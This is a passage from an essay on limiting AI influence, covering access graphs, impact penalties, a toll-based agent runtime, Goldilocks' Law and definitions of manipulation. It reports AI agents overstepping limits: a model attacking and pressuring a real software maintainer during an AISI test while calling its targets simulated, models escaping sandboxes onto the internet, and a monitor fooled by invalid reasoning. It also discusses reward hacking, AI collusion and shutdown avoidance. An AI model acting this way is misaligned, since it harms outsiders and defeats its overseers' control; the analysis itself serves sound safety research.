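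Programs can change the graph by passing their permissions to each other. But a program can pass on only permissions it already has, and only to programs it can reach, so two unconnected parts of the graph will stay separate. Miller and Shapiro call a limit worked out this way an arrangement-only bound. It assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow, so it can reliably show that a program can't affect a file, but otherwise shows only that the program might.

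An inspector can sometimes rule out an effect by reading the programs along a path. In the database example from Karp (2026), the arrows alone don't rule out that program A could make service B delete every record. If the inspector reads B's code and finds that it only ever adds records, A cannot delete any. Miller and Shapiro call this tighter limit a partially behavioural bound, and it holds only until someone rewrites B.

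In some systems, the rules for passing on permissions are so complicated that nobody can calculate who might eventually gain access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that such rules are possible. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread this result as applying to all systems. Other researchers have shown that the calculation can be done for at least three protection systems.

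Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, formally defined these ideas for a small programming language. They distinguish current bounds from eventual ones, and bounds based on the programs' behaviour from those based only on the graph's shape. Aldrich (2021), in *authority question*, describes a language that takes a similar approach to individual functions, by deliberately overestimating which actions each one could perform.

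These methods are useful for safety because they err on the side of caution. They may include effects that will never happen, but they should not miss any that could happen through the channels in the model. The model does not include covert channels.

### A person in the graph

The supplier's manager, who reads the agent's email, does not fit easily into such a graph. Miller and Shapiro keep people outside it. Programs in their model reach the outside world through devices such as screens, which connect to that world "by unexplained means". If the manager is left out of the graph, the inspector can say exactly which addresses the agent can write to, but can say nothing about the production line.

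If the inspector adds the manager as a node, the agent might cause anything the manager could do. The manager could close the line, sue the manufacturer or call a newspaper. Nobody can rule these out by reading code, as they could for service B. The manager can also talk to other people, who become nodes too. If each person can contact 100 others and none of the contacts overlap, the graph includes a million people three steps beyond the manager.

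This enormous bound is correct, because an email might lead the manager to close the line. But the bound is the same for one polite email as for a thousand threatening ones, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart.

Restricting the reader can tighten the bound. Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer acts on the agent's recommendations but cannot pay out more than $500 without a colleague's approval. However persuasive the agent is, it cannot get a larger payment through this clerk alone. The manufacturer has in effect put an access limit on the clerk. This works well for payments because they have to pass through the company's own systems. It doesn't limit what the clerk says to the colleague, and the manufacturer cannot restrict the supplier's manager in the same way.

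### Who makes the forecast

Limiting influence more finely than this requires forecasting it. The system itself is the obvious candidate to make the forecast, since it may know the most about its own plans. Armstrong and Levinstein's original proposal relied on the system to do this.

But the system may describe the world in terms its overseers do not share. Suppose the purchasing agent learned from company records to judge its effect on suppliers by prices and delivery times. It might report that closing the production line would have almost no effect, because another supplier would quickly fill the gap. This would be true of prices and delivery times, but its overseers might take it to mean that nobody would lose their job. Giving the agent a longer list of things to measure would help only if it understood each item as its overseers do.

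A system's judgement can also fail on something much more basic, such as whether the people it affects are real. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation. It tried to get harmful code into a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the test, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If a system starts from that belief, its forecast of harm will be wrong, however carefully it works out the rest.

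In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated responses, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

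After an average of about four such additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The same model could therefore forecast accurately when asked and act as if it had forecast something else. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in six of the seven models they tested, but when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but they suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

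Designers of an influence limit may get a better forecast from a separate conversation, in which the model has no task to finish, than from its reasoning while it works. The working reasoning often contained no forecast. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The mistakes also favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Random errors in a forecast might roughly cancel out over many actions, but errors that consistently favour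 the agent do not. Overman and Bayati's method for adjusting an impact penalty cannot correct such consistent errors.

This evidence comes from models doing very hard tasks with some of their safeguards off, and they may forecast better when ordering parts. It is still enough reason not to base an influence limit on self-assessment alone.

If the overseers make the forecast instead, they can use their own concepts, but they may miss what a more capable system foresees. A beginner at chess can check that each of a grandmaster's moves is legal without knowing where they lead. The overseers in Overman and Bayati's main experiment were copies of a smaller model, and consulting them worked only slightly better than choosing at random.

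Overseers could read the system's reasoning to make up for this, but then they may adopt its mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic, also involving Mythos 5. The company's monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

A designer could require both the system's forecast and its overseers' forecast to fall below the limit. This would stop a plan if either reported that they expected harm, but not if only the system could foresee the harm and it withheld its forecast or had convinced itself the harm would not happen. A separate forecaster with no stake in the plan, such as the Predictor in Scientist AI, would be a better source of forecasts, but nobody has finished building one.

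### Putting a price on each action

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, May 2026) proposes combining an access rule with a forecast. Its runtime, the software through which an agent acts, puts a price, called a toll, on each risky action before allowing it. The approach borrows from insurance, where actuaries estimate what a risk may cost and set money aside for it.

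The operator and the insurer first agree on which parts of the outside world count, which might include bank ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. An action gets a price if it would change the likely state of any of these, compared with the agent doing nothing, and if the agent could not freely and immediately reverse the change by itself.

The contract also gives each priced action a milder fallback, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The toll is the extra risk of acting rather than taking the fallback:

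toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the fallback)

Here ρ turns a range of possible losses into one figure. Chen's standard choice is

ρ(L) = (1/k) × ln E(e^(kL))

where E is the average over the possible losses and k sets how heavily large losses count. Suppose the email to the supplier has a 1% chance of costing the insured company $100,000 and otherwise costs nothing, and saving a draft is harmless. With losses in thousands of dollars and k = 0.05, the toll is about $18,000, even though the average loss is only $1,000.

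Because nobody can calculate the true toll of every action, the runtime subtracts a cautious estimate from a fixed budget. If the estimate for each such email is $20,000 and the budget is $50,000, the agent can send two. The third would exceed the remaining $10,000, so the runtime blocks it, uses the fallback or asks a human. Chen proved that if every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the total true toll of the actions that go ahead cannot exceed the budget. If there is a 95% probability that all the estimates are high enough, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

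The proof is simple, and Chen acknowledges that the statistical difficulty is getting the estimates right. Standard calibration methods assume that new cases resemble old ones, but an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the prices can break that assumption.

This scheme can handle the agent that makes 1,000 payments of $100 to get round a limit on single payments, because the toll on each payment depends on how much the agent has already spent. Suppose the total toll for spending E dollars is Φ(E) = E²/100. A single refund of $100 has a toll of 100. Five refunds of $20 have tolls of 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36, which also add up to 100. Splitting the refund doesn't reduce the toll if all the payments count towards the same total. Chen notes that an operator might still split payments among several companies, sessions or agents, and that the contract needs rules to link these.

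### What the prices enforce

The runtime can enforce its decisions because the agent has no credentials of its own and can only propose actions. If the runtime approves an action, it issues a signed token for that exact action. The token stops working if the relevant data have since changed. This part of the design is an access limit, and without it the agent could ignore the prices.

In Chen's companion paper, three language models proposed changes to a real database through such a runtime. With a low budget, the runtime prevented any loss with all three. After a refusal, some models proposed more priced actions than others, so the money required in reserve for the same task depended on the model.

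In the companion paper, if a request is too garbled for the runtime to tell what the agent wants, the runtime finds up to five plausible interpretations and records the highest price among them. Otherwise a model could appear safer by making more requests that the runtime did not understand. Chen designed the runtime to make the same decision whenever it receives the same inputs under the same contract, so that an auditor can rerun a disputed case.

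An auditor can check whether the runtime applied the contract correctly, but this doesn't show whether the forecast behind the price was accurate. If the forecast put the chance of a loss at 1% and the true chance was 10%, rerunning the case would reproduce the error.

### What goes through free

The agent is not charged for its reasoning or the text it generates. Chen's companion paper starts from the idea that a chatbot "may answer a question without external consequence". That is reasonable for an insurer deciding which events to cover, but it leaves out an oracle's influence. If the agent writes a memo advising its own manager to drop the supplier, and the manager does so, the agent uses none of its budget. Oberman's driver could likewise follow an assistant's directions for years without reducing the assistant's budget.

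The fallbacks also let influence through. In the companion paper, the fallback for an email to a third party is to pass the request to a human, who reads what the agent wrote and decides whether to send it. A careful reviewer may catch a bad email, but a persuasive agent may talk the reviewer into sending it.

The operator could try to measure the influence of text by adding the manager's decisions to the short list of ledgers and databases that count. The runtime would then have to forecast how the manager would react to each sentence, and the list was kept short to avoid that kind of forecasting.

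An agent can also influence a decision by leaving out options. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes agents that choose which options people see. Suppose ten suppliers meet all the manufacturer's rules, but the agent shows the manager only three, with its preferred supplier at the top. A program that checks each of the three will approve them all. The agent has still ruled out seven suppliers without taking any action that a runtime would score.

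Under their remedy, the agent no longer chooses the options. Other software draws up the candidates, and a fixed procedure narrows them down using random numbers that the agent cannot predict. The procedure can also end with no action. In simulated financial decisions, this prevented the agent from guaranteeing the result it wanted, although some options still came up more often than others. A program can enforce these rules because they specify who may do what. But the design does not cover manipulation of the person who makes the final decision.

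Chen also says that the runtime does not protect against stolen credentials or hidden side channels, and that it does not stop every kind of data leak. Chen does not claim that pricing actions will improve overall results, since an agent with no cheaper way to do its job might stop doing it.

### Testing, detection and responsibility

The agent in the AISI incident reached a real person over the internet without exceeding AISI's own access limits, although it bypassed some of GitHub's network restrictions and broke GitHub's terms of service. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and that none of the agents broke out of the test environment. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

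A check on access nevertheless revealed the incident. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff examined the agent's activity, found the attempt on the software project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and no monitoring was in place to detect agents putting pressure on people. AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs.

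Most of the remedies restrict access. AISI is adding finer network controls, and staff must now justify internet access instead of treating it as the default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in these tests. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, which will require some judgement about an action's purpose.

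An OpenAI research model in training got onto the internet, although the rules forbade it. It gained only limited access, which it used to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by IT之家, dates the event to 20 September and says that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was possible because any connection to the internet broke the rule, so nobody had to work out why the model contacted the chatbot or what would result.

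Stopping the run took much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not end automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should end. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI has since built a central system for halting research jobs, called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job has its own identification number, and the software that runs the model checks this number with Control Room before producing output. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software stores recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

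The halt does not require the model or the job-specific code to cooperate. Someone may need a forecast to decide whether to use it, but not to carry it out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they should not be able to contact. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that earlier such tests found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave the models a limited connection.

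Those results reflect badly on the old restrictions, but they also show why an access limit can be tested. A single working route to the internet proves that the system is not closed. Engineers can then block that route and test again. As Lampson warned, they can never be sure that they have found every route, but each test has a clear result. To test a limit on influence, researchers would have to expose people to the system, measure what they did and compare them with people who had not used it.

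Access rules also make it easier to say who is responsible. Each of OpenAI's research jobs that involves agents needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. If something goes wrong, investigators can look up the job, its safety case and who approved it. AISI traced part of its own incident to its decision to accept the risk of open internet access with earlier models, which it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

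Responsibility for influence is harder to settle. Suppose the manufacturer's manager drops a good supplier after reading the agent's memo. The manager made the decision, the agent wrote the advice, and someone else chose to install the agent. The records would show who did each of these things, but not whether the manager would have dropped the supplier anyway.

Access limits are still not sufficient on their own. In an earlier incident in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Employees also need models that can read the company's code and messages, so OpenAI depends more on monitoring and on the models' own good behaviour once it puts them to work. The halt can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, but it cannot recall an email that the supplier has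 already read.

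## How a limit on influence also limits useful work

The manufacturer could keep its agent from ever harming a supplier by forbidding it to affect suppliers at all, but then the agent couldn't order parts. A measure of how much a system changes the world does not show whether the changes are good. A treatment that prevents a million deaths a year and a pathogen that causes a million change the number of deaths by the same amount. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an AI that could cure cancer without changing the world in any important way, but a cure for cancer is an important change. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI in their chemical plant finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. The impact penalty would discourage the AI from going ahead, even though everyone would want it to.

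Suppose a rule stops an AI system from changing the probability of any event by more than ε, compared with the baseline. If every possible future is scored from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the system can raise or lower the average score by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the rule prevents the system from causing a disaster that would lower the average by 0.2, but also from delivering a cure that would raise it by 0.2.

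Nor does this rule suggest a sensible value for ε. Suppose the system uses its whole allowance to help with probability q, and otherwise uses it all to do harm. The expected change is

qε − (1 − q)ε = (2q − 1)ε

It is best to set no limit if q is above one half, and to allow no influence if q is below one half. A limit in between is best only if the first small amount of influence does more good, relative to the harm it risks, than later influence.

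In tests of small agents reported in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), an impact penalty almost always made the agents worse at their task, which was to create or remove patterns in a simulated world. The penalty also made them more destructive towards some patterns that changed at random, because removing newly formed ones brought the world closer to its starting state.

### How useful is useful enough

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system stops being safe as soon as people let it have enough influence to be useful. This assumes that no level of influence is both useful and tolerable, which the argument about text channels does not establish. Whether that is true depends on how useful people need the system to be and how much risk they will accept.

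In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that an AI system needs a great deal of influence to be useful. He assumes that about two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. A weak, harmless system, which he compares to a sponge, is no help because it will not stop them. He thinks a useful system has to carry out a "pivotal" task, one large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers use. He does not recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the task would take.

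Yudkowsky would accept a system that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he argues that developers are not on course to manage even that. He concludes that "There are no pivotal weak uses," reasoning that people cannot perform a pivotal task now, so they would need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and that a system that powerful is dangerous.

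This is a reasonable defence of the premise for one very demanding purpose, but it has little bearing on tasks such as designing a cheaper catalyst or checking aircraft software. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the general claim, since an AI helped mathematicians do something they had failed to do since 1859, and a checker protected them from hidden errors. The proof does not affect the claim about pivotal tasks, because it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

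### Light pressure on a poor objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a useful middle level exists in a mathematical model. In this model, a designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent pursues a proxy, an objective that contains only some information about them. The proxy scores outcomes and ignores how the agent achieves them. The agent knows exactly how the world will respond to each of its plans.

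In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The standard of comparison, V₀, is the best average score that a plan can achieve if it is chosen without any information about the world or the designer's preferences. For the grid, this is roughly how well things go today, because an agent acting at random would struggle to get any change to the software accepted. A catastrophe is a result that scores below some threshold between V₀ and the score when a capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences.

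Marklund and colleagues first show that an unrestricted agent avoids catastrophe only if the proxy contains at least

D / a

bits of information about the true preferences. Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as the result of pursuing an unrelated objective falls further below the threshold. If a is one in a billion and D is 4 bits, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, which would take at least 4 billion answers to questions about which of two outcomes is better. The theorem assumes that learning the score of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a score, and argue that the number would probably remain enormous. That is less certain, because people's preferences have a lot of structure that an agent could learn.

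They then restrict the agent. Instead of taking the plan with the highest proxy score, it chooses the probabilities P with which it will follow each plan, so as to maximise

λ × (average proxy score under P) − KL(P, P₀)

Under P₀, the agent chooses evenly among the best uninformed plans, and KL is a standard measure of how far P is from P₀. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀ and scores V₀ on average. As λ grows, it behaves more like the unrestricted agent.

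The result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that budget and some λ above zero give an average true score higher than V₀. The only other condition is that some of the best uninformed plans must have a chance of turning out better than others. The restricted agent multiplies the probability of each plan by a factor that grows with its proxy score. In the proof, the proxy is a small fraction of the true score plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise the proxy score of a bad plan as that of a good one, so a slight shift towards plans with higher proxy scores raises the average true score.

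Suppose there are 1,000 plans that nobody can tell apart without information. Of these, 500 are good, with a true score of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, and 499 are fair, with a true score of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. The remaining plan is a disaster, with a true score of −1 but a proxy score of 3.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the disaster | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.519 |
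| 1 | 1.1% | 0.530 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.438 |
| 3 | 43.5% | −0.101 |
| 5 | 97.8% | −0.964 |

Moderate pressure gives a better average than either extreme, but it also makes the disaster about ten times as likely as with no pressure. Goldilocks' Law concerns only the average, so the level with the best average may still be intolerable to someone who mainly wants to avoid the disaster.

The restriction does limit influence, with the uninformed agent as the baseline. If the agent's choice of plans stays close to P₀, the outcome probabilities must stay at least as close to their baseline values. But the theorem assumes a finite number of plans and outcomes, and it shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. The designer's proxy may not be suitable, and the theorem doesn't show how to find λ or how large the gain will be.

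Experiments have produced the same rise and fall. In one by Gao and colleagues, described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a fixed model stood in for human judges, and the true reward rose and then declined as training moved the system away from its starting point. However, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves only that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once. It could also fall from the start, in which case any optimization pressure does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy's imperfection does not determine which will happen.

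How much good an agent can do under such a limit depends heavily on the kind of error in its proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, where extremely large errors are not very rare. An agent can then get an enormous proxy score by choosing the actions with extreme errors slightly more often, while staying arbitrarily close to its baseline and doing no more good than the baseline did. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, the same kind of limit can allow large gains. The scoring models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, but they thought that real errors were probably not independent of the true value.

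Goldilocks' Law is therefore evidence against the claim that no middle level can be useful. It does not show that the middle level is useful enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, since a slight improvement on today's grid will not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Marklund and colleagues say that such limits reduce what an AI can achieve. They suggest letting the agent keep learning the designer's preferences while it works, so that the proxy can improve.

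### Capable systems that nobody has to trust

Eric Drexler, whose confidence in confined machines Vinge disputed in 1993, rejects the premise for a different reason. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which is partly drawn from an earlier report, he argues that very capable AI does not have to be a single system with great influence. Several AI models could compete to propose plans, and others could compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Other systems would monitor the work and report to people.

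The systems might collude against the people using them. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is hardest among many different systems that communicate little and answer separate, one-off questions, especially if a single defector can expose the rest. Developers already have ordinary reasons to prefer such arrangements, because varied critics catch more mistakes.

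Suppose one system designs a factory and five others look for hidden flaws. If each critic has a 90% chance of reporting a given flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If they learned from the same data and share a blind spot, all five could miss it nearly one time in ten, even without colluding. Overman and Bayati's overseers, all copies of one model, helped very little, though Drexler's design calls for much more varied systems.

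Adding critics can also block more useful work. If a single objection stops a plan, and each of the five critics independently objects to 5% of sound designs by mistake, the factory's owners will lose about 23% of them. The owners could examine each objection instead, but then they have to decide which system is right about a design they couldn't have produced themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that people can do this. Drexler expects competition between the critics to make it possible, by giving each a reason to expose the others' misleading answers. This seems promising for flaws that a critic can demonstrate, such as a valve that bursts in a test, but less so for effects that would take ten years to appear.

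### Informing and manipulating

Designers could also forbid only the wrong kind of influence, without limiting the amount. For example, they could allow a system that writes text to inform people but not to manipulate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person genuinely endorses the new belief. According to the report, researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction in practice.

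Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence without having to define manipulation. They consider a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. When a user wants to stop, the chatbot might ignore the request and open a new window, or it might steer the conversation so that the user never asks. They want to rule out both behaviours.

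Their first condition is obedience, which means that the system always shuts down when the person asks. The second, vigilance, concerns the person. If k is everything the person knows, U is how well things go for them, and U₀ is how well things would go if the system shut down, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever

E(U | k) < E(U₀ | k)

A system could get around both conditions by making itself indispensable. If it ran the whole electricity network, shutting it down would be so harmful that a vigilant person would never ask it to shut down. The third condition, caution, therefore requires the average of U₀ to be at least zero, where zero is a neutral level the person would accept.

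A system that is obedient, cautious and keeps the person vigilant will leave them at or above the neutral level of zero on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the person asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which is worth at least zero because the system is cautious.

Carey and Everitt say that these conditions prevent a system from avoiding shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. The conditions still allow other manipulation, as long as the system does enough good to make up for it. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would still want to keep it running. The system could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

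The definition depends on the system's actions and their results, so testers don't need to know its intentions. This is an advantage over definitions that depend on intentions, which may not exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, treats manipulation as deliberately undermining honesty, transparency and human autonomy. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether terms like "manipulation" apply when a system influences someone and no human intended it.

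### Accurate advice that the reader cannot follow

Much of the most useful advice from a capable system would be accurate but too difficult for the reader to understand, like the instructions that Alice carries out. Suppose an oracle gives a chemist a correct recipe for a catalyst. The chemist cannot follow the reasoning behind it and uses it because the oracle's last 50 recipes worked.

The chemist is not rationally persuaded in the sense the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, because the chemist trusts the source but cannot assess the argument. If the oracle has a goal of its own, the recipe could even count as manipulation, because the chemist does not understand it. But the oracle has not undermined the chemist's honesty or judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in how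 people decide, and the recipe does neither. Patients follow doctors' advice in much the same way, and few people would call that manipulation.

Carey and Everitt's conditions give a clearer answer, but they may allow too much. Suppose refusing a recipe counts as shutting the oracle down and has a value of 0. Half the recipes suit the chemist's factory and gain 3 each, while the unsuitable half lose 2 each. If the oracle tells the chemist which are suitable, the chemist uses only those and averages 1.5 per recipe. If it keeps quiet, the chemist can use them all and average 0.5, which is still above 0, so a chemist who does this counts as vigilant. The oracle can therefore withhold a fact that would have changed half the chemist's decisions without breaking any of the conditions. If the unsuitable recipes lost 4 instead of 2, a vigilant chemist would have to refuse every recipe unless the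 oracle gave more information.

A rule that the oracle must disclose everything relevant would fix this case, but somebody would have to decide what is relevant. Suppose two recipes are equally cheap and equally safe, but the second needs fresh advice from the oracle every month. The oracle recommends the second, and everything it writes is true. The chemist understands no less than they would with the first recipe. A designer who objects has to believe that depending on the oracle is bad enough for the chemist to matter.

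### Who judges which influence is wrong

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definitions of vigilance and caution are "value-laden", because both contain U, the person's true values. If designers could write U down, they could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions from people. Carey and Everitt suggest rough substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or attainable utility preservation for caution. They expect some substitutes to fall short, because the paper's guarantee requires the person to be vigilant with probability one.

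On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether anyone could define side effects independently of what people want. Victoria Krakovna, who had helped develop an impact measure called relative reachability, replied that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value.

A program can apply a rule about channels without making this judgement. Someone at the manufacturer has already decided which suppliers to approve, so the program only has to check each email's address against the list. A rule against manipulating suppliers would require a new judgement for every email.

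That is a serious loss if the restricted system makes the judgement or can search for weak points in it. People often want a limit because they may have given the system the wrong values, and a limit that relies on the same values can fail along with them. For instance, designers who see nothing wrong with dependence will reward the oracle for recipes that create it, and their rule against harmful influence will allow those recipes. A rule that allows the chemist only ten questions a month would still restrict the oracle despite the designers' mistake. Relying on judgement is also a loss when the people affected disagree about what is good for them and have no accepted way of settling it.

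Judging which effects are harmful helps where people agree about a particular harm and someone outside the system can check for it. A chemical plant that distinguishes toxic waste from oxygen is better than one that only counts kilograms, and it can capture carbon dioxide without a penalty. The judgement also helps when good and bad effects pass through the same channel, because a list of approved addresses cannot separate an honest warning from a false one. The manufacturer could forbid its agent to tell suppliers anything false about future orders. Few people would dispute the value behind that rule, and an auditor could compare each email with the order book. The agent could still tell the supplier that the manufacturer will buy fewer parts next quarter. If the supplier then closed a production line, the agent would have had a large effect without breaking the rule, because the manufacturer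 had decided that suppliers should know the truth.
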